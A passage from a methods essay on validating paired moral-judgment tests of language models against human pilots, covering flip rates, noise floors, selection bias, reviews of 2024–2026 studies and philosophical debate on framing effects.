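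A strict solution is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that a pair needs a p-value below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but multiplies the required sample by about 2.4. Telling flip rates of 20% and 12% apart would then take nearly 800 people on each side. If the pilot is only a first screen, accepting some false alarms and testing the flagged pairs again takes fewer people.

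If an equivalence test has 80% power, about 20 of 100 perfectly invariant pairs will fail to qualify. A pair whose true shift is exactly at the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. The tester therefore loses some good pairs but lets through few bad ones, which is usually preferable when the pairs will be used to find faults in a model.

Keeping only the pairs with the lowest flip rates in a pilot can also make people look more consistent than they are. Suppose 100 pairs all have a true flip rate of 15%, and 40 people judge each one. Some pairs will have fewer flips by chance. If the tester keeps the 20 pairs with the lowest rates, their average will be about 8% in the pilot but about 15% when new people judge them. Compared with the pilot average, a model that flips on 15% of those pairs would look nearly twice as unstable as people, although its rate is the same as theirs.

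To avoid this, the tester should collect verdicts on the chosen pairs from a new sample of people and use only those verdicts to calculate the human flip rate. If recruiting again is impractical, the tester can randomly split the original participants in half, choose pairs using one half's verdicts, and measure the flip rate in the other half.

*CogGym* (2026), a project that compares people and models on psychology experiments, repeats earlier experiments with new participants and excludes experiments whose results don't replicate. But if researchers then used the same original and new data to estimate how reliable people are, the estimate would be too high, because they would have already removed the experiments in which the two datasets disagreed.

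### Who takes part and what to report

All of these calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the people the tester wants to describe, and a larger sample doesn't correct for one-sided recruitment. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, 86% of participants had a European cultural background and about 70% were under 35. The 63 people in *PICon* came from snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. People who know each other may think alike, so this sample could be less informative than one of the same size recruited independently.

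*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. People should get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the system. The education requirement makes sense for tests of ability but less sense for a moral pilot, because excluding people without that education would change whose moral judgments the flip rate describes.

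For tests without a human baseline, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to explain why a comparison with people would not be appropriate or feasible, and to provide another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment. A tester who skips the pilot could follow the same rule by stating whether the invariance claim rests on the author's opinion or on annotators' ratings.

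A pilot report should include the two-by-two table and the repeat flip rates for every pair. It should also state how many pairs the tester tried and dropped, and whether the people whose answers were used to choose the pairs were different from the people who supplied the final flip rates.

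## How have tests of language models used people so far?

In three tests published in 2026, people mainly looked for mistakes in edited stories, filtered out unsuitable distractions or checked a scoring program. Other researchers have collected people's moral verdicts and compared them with models'. In some of these comparisons only the models changed their verdicts, in others both people and models did, and in one mainly people did.

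### Two reviewers and 100 edited stories

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three "surface" edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one. Two "point-of-view" edits retold the story in a plainer first person or in the third person. The other six added a persuasive line, such as a claim that the narrator's friends all took their side. Four other models then judged the originals and the rewrites, and could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

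Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites. They answered five yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the central conflict was still there and whether anything had changed by accident. Both thought the conflict was still there in all 100, and both gave an overall pass to 94.

The two reviewers agreed much less about accidental changes. One found them in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and they gave the same answer for only 75 of the 100. These totals imply that they flagged exactly one rewrite in common. Random flagging at the same rates would produce one or two in common, so the reviewers agreed no more than they would have by chance. At least one of them saw an accidental change in 26 of the 100 rewrites.

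The reviewers also didn't judge who was at fault, so the audit can't show whether an edit would change a person's verdict. In one published example, a surface edit removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Many readers would think someone's weight matters to an argument about their body. If people's verdicts changed too, the tester would have a reason to question the pair before treating the models' changes as errors.

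Some of the persuasive lines raise the same problem. In another post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her very anxious. The edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A persuasive line can give the reader new evidence, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't treat this as simply a failure. People might also think worse of someone who insists on his innocence, but we would need their verdicts on both versions to know.

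Reddit users had judged only the original posts, and in public comments, so their verdicts can't replace a pilot.

### How often does a model disagree with itself?

On average, the four models changed their verdict in 7.5% of story pairs after a surface edit, 10.8% after a persuasive line and 24.3% after a change in point of view.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also ran each original post three times and measured the share of posts on which a model didn't give the same verdict every time. They used this share, which ranged from about 4% to 13%, as a *noise floor*, an estimate of how often verdicts vary when the post hasn't changed. They concluded that the effect of surface edits was mostly within the noise, while that of point-of-view edits was clearly above it.

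A model's noise floor, like the repeat flip rate for people, measures how often verdicts change when the same case is repeated. This one is too high to compare with the human rate because it uses three runs, which have more chances to disagree than two.

Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and a model blames the narrator with probability p on each run. Three runs all agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, so they fail to agree with probability 3p(1 − p). The repeat flip rate, the probability that two runs differ, is 2p(1 − p). The three-run disagreement rate is therefore 1.5 times the repeat flip rate.

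The flip rates also used a steadier baseline than a single run, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each verdict on an edited story with the most common verdict from the three runs of the original. The chance that a fourth run of the original would differ from that majority is the three-run figure multiplied by (1 + 4p(1 − p))/3, where p is the chance that the model gives one of the two possible verdicts. This multiplier is about one third if the model almost always gives the same verdict, and two thirds if it gives each verdict half the time.

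The table applies this range to each model's noise floor. It is approximate because the models had five verdicts to choose from.

| Model | Three runs not unanimous | Expected flips with no edit | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
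| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

For three of the four models, surface edits caused more flips than the models' own instability would explain. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface edits, while one to three percent would be expected from running the same post again. Noise could explain all of DeepSeek's flips. This difference doesn't show in the average over the four models because DeepSeek's high noise floor raises the average floor.

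The excess still doesn't show that the models were at fault, since some surface edits probably did change the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also repeated only the original versions, but a tester needs to repeat the edited versions too, as in tests with people.

Models changed their verdicts more often in close cases, much as people did in the kidney experiments. A model changed its verdict after 54% of edits when it had first decided that nobody was at fault, but after only 9% when it had first blamed the other party.

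A model's noise floor also depends on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva set it to 0.4. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely word, so it nearly always repeats its verdict and the noise floor is close to zero.

A temperature of 0 doesn't make a flip more meaningful, though. Suppose an edit lowers a model's probability of answering "wrong" from 51% to 49%. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "wrong" about half the time for either version, and a tester would need thousands of runs to notice the difference. At 0, its verdict flips every time. People have no such setting, so a model that always repeats its answer at a temperature of 0 isn't necessarily more decided than a person who sometimes wavers.

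### Did the story change or the question?

The 24.3% flip rate for point-of-view edits is well above the noise floor, but the retelling may not have caused all of those flips, because the question also changed. For the original posts, the models judged whether the poster was "the asshole", and for the first-person retellings, they judged whether the author was "in the wrong". These questions can have different answers, because a person can be in the wrong without being an asshole.

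Changing only the prompt can have a large effect. In a smaller test on 100 unedited posts, the models changed their verdict 22.8% of the time when they had to explain their reasoning before the verdict instead of after it. They changed it 22.5% of the time when the same instructions moved to the system prompt, the background instructions a model gets before the user's message. These posts were more contested than the full set because the researchers chose equal numbers for each of the four main verdicts. Even so, the rates are close enough to 24.3% that the new question could account for much of the point-of-view result.

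Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can also change how deliberate an act seems or how close the reader feels to the people involved. Either change could affect a fair judgment. A pilot could separate these explanations by asking two groups the same question, one about the original and the other about the retelling.

### Distractions chosen by hand

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant material before moral questions without changing the questions themselves. For example, a model might read a paragraph about a foul smell, then have to choose between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run.

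The researchers took 30 short texts and 30 images from psychology collections in which people had rated how pleasant each item was. They removed extreme items by hand, because something like a death in the family might excuse someone from their usual duties and would therefore be relevant. This is a careful way to choose distractions, but the researchers decided for themselves what was irrelevant. The earlier ratings measured only pleasantness, so they can't confirm that the items had no effect on people's moral verdicts.

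The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In clear-cut cases, its probability of choosing the action that followed a moral rule fell by more than 30 percentage points on average after an unpleasant text. But neutral and pleasant texts also lowered it. Compared with a neutral text, an unpleasant one lowered the probability by at most about 10 points in any of the four models tested. Most of Llama's fall therefore seems to have come from adding any text, regardless of its content.

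The length of the distractions may explain this. They averaged 941 characters, while the everyday situations in another part of the study averaged 57. A small model might lose track of a short question after a long, unrelated story. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect on those everyday situations or on longer Reddit posts.

A neutral text is a useful control for a human pilot too. If people changed their verdicts after any long introduction, the tester couldn't attribute the change to the foul smell.

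As evidence about people, Shaw and colleagues cite older experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. These experiments can't supply a human flip rate for the new test because they measured whether people helped someone, not how they judged a written case, and they changed the room instead of the text. As described earlier, much of the research on such influences has also failed to replicate. Shaw and colleagues mention critics' objections to the experiments without taking a side.

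A pilot of the clear-cut cases would be fairly cheap. If almost everyone would help the victim whatever they had just read, about 60 people could be enough to show that people rarely change their verdicts.

### The case for irrelevance by argument

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that some features shouldn't affect a model's verdict, whether or not they affect people's. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user describes one of 200 dilemmas, gives one reason for an action and one against it, and asks what to do. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

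Reversing the order of the two reasons flipped the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one flipped it in 10–24%. Tennant and colleagues compare this to a calculator giving 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. On this view, we can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing the right answer or how people would respond.

The comparison works best when both reasons are in the same message, but in that case their order had no significant effect on the models' average recommendation. When the reasons came in separate messages, the order had a clear effect, and the models tended to side with the later reason. In a conversation, the order of reasons can be informative. For example, a friend who lists the advantages of a new job and then says "but I'd have to leave my mother" may be showing which consideration troubles them most.

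Tennant and colleagues note that users might raise a point later to persuade the model, so the order of the points could hint at what the user wants to do. They think a model's judgment shouldn't depend on that either. A good human adviser might disagree, or might agree and still give different advice when the order changes. A pilot with people in the adviser's role could show how often their advice depends on the order, but not whether it should.

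The study also tested how models respond when users state their own view. Three of the four models moved toward that view, but the average shift was only 2% to 6.5% of the scale.

People had a small part in the study. A language model scored each piece of advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). Two human raters checked its scores on 50 answers from each model, but did not give their own verdicts on the dilemmas. The raters gave exactly the same score as each other 94% of the time, and the same score as the scoring model 86% of the time.

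Scoring errors can produce false flips. If a model says "it depends" in both conversations and the scorer puts one answer just above zero and the other just below, the recommendation appears to reverse. Some flips may also be ordinary instability. The researchers set the temperature to 0, but they acknowledge that commercial models can still give different answers to the same prompt.

Other paired tests could copy how the study added an irrelevant remark about the weather to some conversations and a new, relevant fact to others. For example, a user thinking of exposing a resort's unethical practices might mention having no internet access and leaving in two hours. The models' advice moved by up to 0.66 points on average toward what the new fact favored. This shows that the models could change their advice when given a reason to, which a test with only irrelevant edits can't show.

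The remark about the weather barely changed the average recommendation, but that is a net shift, whereas the figures for order count individual flips. The two results therefore don't show that models are much better at ignoring the weather than at ignoring order.

### Only the model moves

Comparing models with people is most useful when it reveals a problem that only the models have. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested people and models on moral questions with different wordings. The models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reversed, while people did not.

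The wallet story shows why this produces a flip. Suppose a tester asks "Is it wrong to keep the money?" and then "Is it acceptable to keep the money?" A respondent who answers "no" to both has said that keeping the money is neither wrong nor acceptable. The story and the moral issue are the same in both questions. People didn't share this preference for "no", so confusing questions are a less likely explanation.

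In a reanalysis, Huang (2026) attributes the effect to the order of the answers and the wording of the question, not to a general preference for "no". On either explanation, the model's verdict depends on something other than the moral issue, but the remedies differ. If the cause is the word "no", a tester can replace "yes" and "no" with descriptions of the two actions. If the cause is the order of the answers, it could also affect the choice between those descriptions, so the tester would need to reverse the order in half of the trials.

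Sauter and Schirmer guarded against both problems by asking each model about every scenario in three question formats, with the actions in both orders, and repeating each combination ten times. Averaging the 60 answers removes most of the effect of the format, so the result better reflects the effect of the story. But it also hides the instability that a user would meet when asking once. A tester who wants to know how reliable a model is in ordinary use should also report the flips between formats.

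People need to see both answer orders too. Otherwise, answer order can make the model flip but can't make a person flip.

Other researchers have found that people and models differ in degree. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that the framing of a moral scenario shifted people's judgments, but shifted models' judgments more. In results like this, people's judgments are not a fixed standard for the model to meet.

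### Both move

Sauter and Schirmer compared 22 models with their 132 survey participants. In each scenario, one of two possible actions breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". In one scenario, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers varied the scenarios in three ways. The first was to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes. The second was to describe someone's suffering, such as the hostages' screams, and the third was to replace strangers with people close to the reader, such as family.

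| What the edit did | Rise in the share of people who chose to break the rule | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spelled out the benefits | 8.3 points | 4 to 13 |
| Described the suffering | 10.5 points | 4 to 18 |
| Made the people affected close to the reader | 12.2 points | 5 to 19 |

In unedited cases, 57% of people's choices broke the rule. Nearly all the models shifted in the same direction as people, mostly by 5 to 15 points. By this measure, people and models reacted similarly.

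Sauter and Schirmer emphasize that most models responded most strongly to the benefits, whereas people responded most strongly to close relationships. But the confidence intervals for people overlap almost completely, so the survey can't establish which edit affected them most. Participants were also told to follow their first intuition, which may have influenced the ranking. Sauter and Schirmer point out that weighing consequences tends to take more deliberate thought than reacting to suffering or family ties.

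They also tested whether the edits shifted people's and models' judgments most in the same scenarios. The match was weak. The 66 correlations, one for each model and type of edit, averaged only about 0.17. The highest was 0.61, and 18 were negative. A model that agreed with people on the unedited scenarios did not necessarily respond to the edits as they did.

However, some of this mismatch is probably due to the small survey. With about 33 people per version, chance alone would make the human shifts vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of roughly 10 or 11 points. For the edits that spelled out the benefits, the actual standard deviation was about 11 points, so people may have responded about equally in every scenario. If so, the measured differences are due to chance, and no model could reliably match them. For the other two edits, the standard deviation was 15 or 16 points,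 so about half of the variance could reflect real differences between scenarios.

The participants weren't paid and were mostly European. Another group might respond differently, particularly to the edits about family, since obligations to relatives vary between cultures.

Sauter and Schirmer varied features they thought were morally relevant, so their survey was also not a pilot of the claim that an irrelevant edit leaves verdicts unchanged. They acknowledge that they didn't include irrelevant edits as a control, which makes it hard to tell how much of the shift came from the content of an edit. Two of the three edits also lengthened the story by about ten words, and an added clause about the weather would have shown whether extra text alone had any effect.

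People and models are similar on average but differ greatly in particular scenarios. In one, the choice is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers spelled out the harm a ban would prevent, people shifted moderately, but some models went from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it. In scenarios with an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, the edits shifted people a lot and the models hardly at all. These examples show why a tester shouldn't assume that one pattern applies to every pair, but they need checking with more people because the survey's estimate for any one scenario is very imprecise.

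### Only people move

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues compared ratings of 30 scenarios with ratings of reworded versions. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets.

| Who rated the scenarios | Average size of the change in rating | Correlation between original and reworded ratings |
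|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 points | 0.54 |
| Centaur | 1.25 points | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 points | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 points | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 points | 0.99 |

One scenario describes someone who works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully", people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. In another scenario, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". When a one-letter change made this "to shave him", people's rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's stayed close to −4.

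The average human rating crossed the midpoint in 8 of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. Each participant saw only one set, so these crossings are the closest the data come to showing that people changed their verdicts.

The claim that only people change their ratings when a case is reworded fits GPT-4o-mini better than the other models. Llama and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, changed their ratings about half as much as people did. The correlations between their ratings of the original and reworded cases did not differ significantly from the human correlation after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. All four models are old by 2026 standards, so these results don't show how current models would respond.

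People may have changed their ratings partly because some of the reworded scenarios puzzled them. On average, they rated each of the 30 reworded scenarios less extremely than its original. Some of the new versions were harmless, so a milder rating makes sense. Others were strange, such as closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in, and someone who doesn't know what to make of a story may choose a number near the middle. The instructions told both people and models that odd wording wasn't a mistake, but that didn't make every story easy to judge. Puzzlement can't easily explain the result for the prisoners, though, because people moved clearly from approval to disapproval.

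GPT-4o-mini would have passed an invariance test that used only irrelevant edits, because it gave nearly the same rating when a few words changed. Schröder and colleagues' pairs show that it may pass such a test by overlooking the edits. A paired test therefore also needs edits that should change the verdict, and human ratings can help identify them. People's reaction to "rightfully convicted" is good evidence that they noticed the change and thought it mattered.

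### What counts as moving?

A result can appear to fit one of these patterns only because the tester measured people and models differently. In one version of the wallet example, 40% of people flipped but the net shift was zero. If a model also flips on 40 of 100 pairs, equally often in each direction, a tester who compares the model's flip rate with the human net shift would wrongly conclude that only the model changes its verdicts. Both the flip rates and the net shifts are the same.

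This mistake is easy to make because researchers can readily ask a model about both versions, while many human experiments show each participant only one. Sauter and Schirmer's survey and Schröder and colleagues' experiment both used this one-version design, so the fair comparison for their results is the model's net shift on the same scenarios.

Sauter and Schirmer compare the shift in people's verdicts with the shift in a model's, but they treat all the participants as a single respondent. If 57% of people choose to break a rule, this combined respondent has a 57% probability of breaking it, which they compare with the model's probability of doing so. This works for measuring an average shift but is less suitable for measuring how decided people are.

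If a model chooses an action 57% of the time, asking it the same question twice will produce two different answers about 49% of the time. But a group of people split 57% to 43% may consist mostly of people with settled answers, as with one of the kidney choices. Sauter and Schirmer found that 60% of their scenarios divided people fairly evenly, with between 30% and 70% choosing to break the rule. The newer Claude models and the GPT models had probabilities in that range for at most 20% of the scenarios, and Sauter and Schirmer describe these models as overconfident. But the survey can't show that the models were more certain than the individual participants.

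Under the same definition, the combined human respondent flips when the majority changes sides between versions. This can happen when only a few people would change their verdicts. If 51% choose to break the rule in one version and 49% in the other, the combined respondent has flipped, though as few as 2% of people may have changed their verdicts. If the share rises from 55% to 95%, the combined respondent hasn't flipped, though at least 40% of people would have changed theirs.

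A tester needs flip rates and repeat flip rates for both people and the model to place a pair in the right pattern. It also matters when the tester looks at the human verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer, and Schröder and colleagues, compared the models' verdicts with people's but did not use the human verdicts to decide which pairs to keep. In a pilot, the tester would look at the human verdicts first and could still rewrite or drop the story about body image before counting any model's flip as a fault.

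## If people flip, is the feature relevant or are the people mistaken?

The number of flips can't show whether the feature is relevant or people are mistaken. If people change their verdicts between the two wallet stories more often than when they judge the same story twice, the finder's sex may matter morally, or people may have inferred something else from it, misread one of the stories, or judged unfairly. Follow-up questions can separate most of these explanations, but it takes a moral argument to tell a feature that matters from a prejudice that people openly defend.

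### Four explanations for the same flips

Suppose a large pilot finds that 25% of people flip between the man's story and the woman's, compared with 13% when the same story is repeated, and that in most of the extra flips people condemn only the man.

Some people may think the finder's sex matters. They would say so if asked, and would keep their two verdicts after seeing the stories side by side. Treating sex as relevant sounds odd, but the same pattern could appear if the finder were 14 in one version and 40 in the other, and many people would agree that a child is less responsible.

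Others may be reacting to something the edit led them to assume. If they picture the woman with children to feed, they will say that sex makes no difference but need does. Most of their flips should disappear if both stories say that the finder lives alone.

A misreading adds to the excess only if the edit causes it, because ordinary carelessness also produces flips on repeats. Suppose the story says the wallet belongs to a woman. "He keeps the money because his rent is due" is clear, but in "She keeps the money because her rent is due", some readers may think the wallet's owner owes the rent. They would describe the story incorrectly if asked, and clearer wording would remove their flips.

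Finally, people may be biased. They may judge the man more harshly even though they understand both stories, picture the same circumstances and say that sex shouldn't count.

| Explanation | Does the finder's sex count? | Assumptions about the finder | Description of the story | Verdicts after seeing both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature matters | Yes | Same | Correct | Still different |
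| The edit suggested another fact | No, but the other fact does | Different | Correct | Different until the story settles that fact |
| People misread a version | No | Same | Wrong for one version | Same, once they read it correctly |
| People are biased | No | Same | Correct | Usually the same |

Someone who openly believes that women deserve more leniency than men would also fit the top row. Their answers would look just like those of someone who excuses the 14-year-old, so the tester has to argue that age is a good reason for leniency and sex is not.

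In the original wallet example, 16 people in 100 flipped between versions, but about 13 would have flipped anyway on a repeat of the same version. If a study asked only the people who flipped why they did so, most of them would be explaining a change that happened by chance.

A better approach is to ask everyone the same questions and compare excess flip rates. Suppose 20% of people say the finder's sex counts. If the excess is 40 points among them and 5 points among everyone else, two thirds of the overall 12-point excess comes from people who say sex counts. If the excess is 12 points in both groups, whether people say sex counts has little to do with how they judge. But people answer these questions after giving their verdicts, so some may say sex counts to defend a flip they remember.

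### How often do flips mean that people are wrong?

Philosophers have debated this question using experiments on the order and wording of moral cases. In 2008, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that these framing effects undermine moral intuitions, which he defined as strong, immediate moral beliefs. He reasoned that an intuition is unreliable in circumstances where an irrelevant change can alter it. Since this happens in many circumstances, and we ought to know that it does, he concluded that we aren't justified in trusting our intuitions in those circumstances without an independent argument for them. He didn't set an exact threshold for how likely error must be, but he thought a belief isn't justified if it is reasonable to give it a 45% chance of being wrong.

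Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that Sinnott-Armstrong's argument works only if framing effects are large. He hadn't calculated how often they change a verdict, so she tried to calculate this by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's.

In one of Demaree-Cotton's examples, a man lies about a defect to sell his car. Participants rated the lie both when the buyer was a stranger and when she was a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton concluded that the order determined the judgment of 22% of people and made no difference to the other 78%.

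Across 30 statistically significant effects, the unchanged share averaged 80% and ranged from 60% to 96%. Only four values were below 70%, and three of those came from one experiment with 25 people in each group. She thinks 80% is good enough for a belief that further evidence could still overturn, though she admits her intuitions about the threshold aren't strong.

Subtraction gives only the lowest possible flip rate. In the car example that is 22%, but up to 46% of people could have answered differently in the other order. Calculating both limits for all 30 of her effects gives an average flip rate between 20% and 69%. The share of people whose answers stay the same could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 80%, and her estimate is the top of that range.

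However, if a feature is irrelevant and exactly one of two opposite verdicts is right, the error rate can be as low as half the flip rate, because each flip contains one wrong verdict and one right one. A flip rate of 20% therefore means that at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong, and a flip rate of 69% means that at least 34% are. To show an error rate of 45% from flips alone, Sinnott-Armstrong would need 90% of people to flip.

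The experiments in which each person judged both versions don't come close to that. In *Fallible but improvable*, where 62% of paired ratings differed, the minimum error rate would be 31% even if every difference were a flip. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion from their within-subject experiment covers only some moral judgments, whereas the 2008 claim was about intuitions in general.

So the within-subject results undermine the 80% figure, but Demaree-Cotton is still right that nobody has shown that the error rate is near 45%, though nobody has shown that it is low either. People who give the same verdict twice can be wrong both times, so flips give only a minimum for the error rate.

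The two sides also disagree about how much reliability is enough. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in their study of repeated dilemmas, point out that an airplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard, and that moral mistakes can cost lives. They found that 14% of people reversed their verdict on an identical dilemma after a week, so at least 7% of verdicts were wrong even with no change in framing. A count of flips also misses edits that change how strongly people hold a view but not the view itself, a possibility Andow raises in *Reliable but not home free?*.

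Both sides of this dispute assume that order and wording are morally irrelevant, and they count changed verdicts as errors on that basis. Demaree-Cotton says explicitly that calling something a "frame" depends on moral assumptions. Neither side's argument supports a tester who does the reverse and uses flips to decide whether a feature is relevant.

### Asking what people assumed

Some experiments change the person in a dilemma from a stranger, such as "Jim", to "you". Sinnott-Armstrong considers this change irrelevant, but Demaree-Cotton doubts that it is, because readers know things about themselves that they don't know about Jim, including their motives, how the act would affect them afterwards, and whether they could carry it out.

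In one dilemma she discusses, either Jim or "you", depending on the version, can save a group of people only by shooting one of them. Among people who weren't philosophers, 53% said that Jim was morally obligated to shoot, but only 19% said so about "you". Among philosophers, the figures were 9% for Jim and 36% for "you". These opposite shifts don't rule out her explanation. The two groups should have moved in the same direction if the edit had given everyone the same extra information, but "you" refers to a different person for each reader.

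A pilot could ask people how confident they are that the person would succeed, and how much they think the person would suffer afterwards. If the answers differ between "Jim" and "you", the tester can state both facts in the story and run the pair again. If the flips then disappear, people were probably responding to those facts.

In the wallet pair, the questions about children and income serve the same purpose, but the tester has to compare the excess as well as the answers, because people may assume that the woman has children without that assumption affecting their verdict. The tester should give new participants a pair in which both finders live alone and see whether the excess falls. If it doesn't, children were not the main explanation.

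### Asking whether the feature should count

Participants in the wallet protocol also say whether it should matter if the finder is a man or a woman. People can understand "matter" in different ways, which can greatly change their answers.

Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked people about particular facts in trolley cases, for example whether the death of the man on the footbridge counts against pushing him. In one experiment, only 72% of people agreed with statements like this, though even someone who approves of pushing the man could be expected to agree that his death counts against it.

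Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some people had instead answered whether the agent should push the man. He repeated two of the experiments with 427 and 399 people, giving some the original wording and others a revised version. The revised version started with a practice question about buying a watch. It then asked what the agent should do, so that people could give their overall verdict before being asked whether the death, "evaluated on its own", counted against the action. People answered "agree" or "disagree" instead of using a six-point scale.

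| | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the fact counted, first experiment | 70% | 90% |
| Agreed that the fact counted, second experiment | 66% | 87% |
| Gave inconsistent answers across the two trolley cases, first experiment | 23% | 10% |
| Gave inconsistent answers across the two trolley cases, second experiment | 26% | 12% |

People answered inconsistently if, for example, they said that a bystander's death counts against pushing him but not against diverting the trolley into him. The revised questions also removed an order effect. With the original wording, 91% of people who read the diversion case first agreed that saving five people counted in favor of diverting the trolley, compared with only 62% of those who read the footbridge case first. With the revised wording, the figures were 95% and 93%.

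About 90% is probably close to the maximum for an online survey, because only 89–90% of the same participants could work out who was shortest from a sentence comparing three people's heights.

Dabbagh changed several things at once, so his experiments can't show which of them helped. He also acknowledges that the revised statement combined two claims, that the death was a negative aspect of the action and that it counted against doing it. Some people may have agreed because the first claim was easier to accept. "Agree" was also always the expected answer, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have raised the percentages.

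A better question for the wallet pilot would be: "Think only about the fact that the finder was a woman, leaving aside anything else you assumed about her. Does that fact count in favor of keeping the money, count against it, or make no difference?" This separates the finder's sex from whatever people inferred from it, and it doesn't suggest an answer for them to agree with. The tester should ask the same question about two other details, the unpaid rent and the color of the wallet. Someone who says the color counts probably wasn't paying attention or didn't understand the question.

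Even when people answer clearly, what they endorse may not match how they judge. If they say the finder's sex makes no difference but still show an excess of flips, the likely explanations are bias or an inference that the other questions missed.

### Letting people reconsider

Someone who has judged the man and the woman differently may regard the difference as a mistake once they notice it. *Fallible but improvable* tested whether people revise such verdicts. The researchers ran two exploratory studies, with 148 and 451 people, and then a main experiment with 1,313. People in the main experiment judged their five pairs a second time in one of three ways. One group saw the cases one at a time, as before. Another saw both cases of a pair on the same screen. A third also saw them together, but first looked at their own earlier answers and said whether those answers were consistent.

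The table covers the pairs whose two cases people had rated differently in the first round.

| Second round | Gap unchanged | Gap larger | Gap smaller or gone | Gap gone completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 37% | 7% | 56% | 38% |
| Both cases together | 25% | 7% | 68% | 52% |
| Both together, after the consistency question | 29% | 5% | 66% | 51% |

Overall, people reduced 63% of the gaps and removed 46% completely. But chance, memory or further thought removed 38% even when people saw the cases separately, so seeing the cases together accounts for only about 14 points of the 52%.

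A score that combined all five pairs fell by an average of 48% with the consistency question and 38% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who recognized their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some of them left their answers alone, and other people became more consistent without ever saying they had been inconsistent.

The researchers describe these revisions as improvements because they consider the paired cases morally equivalent. If a difference between two cases does matter, making the verdicts match makes them worse. Nearly half of the gaps between verdicts remained in some form even when participants saw both cases on one screen. Some participants whose verdicts still differed may not have cared about consistency, and others may have thought the cases were morally different.

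A verdict given side by side is not automatically the better one either, because showing two acts together can itself reverse people's ratings, as Landy and colleagues found.

In the wallet pilot, the researcher should ask people to reconsider their verdicts after all the other questions, because doing so reveals the edit. The researcher could show everyone both stories, ask for a new verdict on each, and ask anyone who still gives two different verdicts to explain why. The researcher could also record which verdict people change. If most of those who had condemned only the man now excuse him too, they presumably think they were too hard on him, whereas if they now condemn the woman, they presumably think they were too easy on her.

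A comparison pair would show whether people are correcting a mistake or just trying to look consistent. For example, the finder could look for the owner first in one version and keep the money immediately in the other. People who judged those versions differently should mostly keep doing so. If they make these verdicts match as readily as their verdicts about the man and the woman, the procedure is probably measuring a wish to appear consistent.

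### When hardly anyone flips

A flip rate near zero can also mislead. Suppose the wallet belongs to a wealthy tourist in one version and to a pensioner who needs the money for medicine in the other. Nearly everyone may answer "wrong" to both, so almost nobody flips, but most would still say that taking the pensioner's money is worse. The feature matters, but the act is too clearly wrong in both versions for it to change a yes-or-no verdict. Asking people to rate how wrong the act is would reveal the difference.

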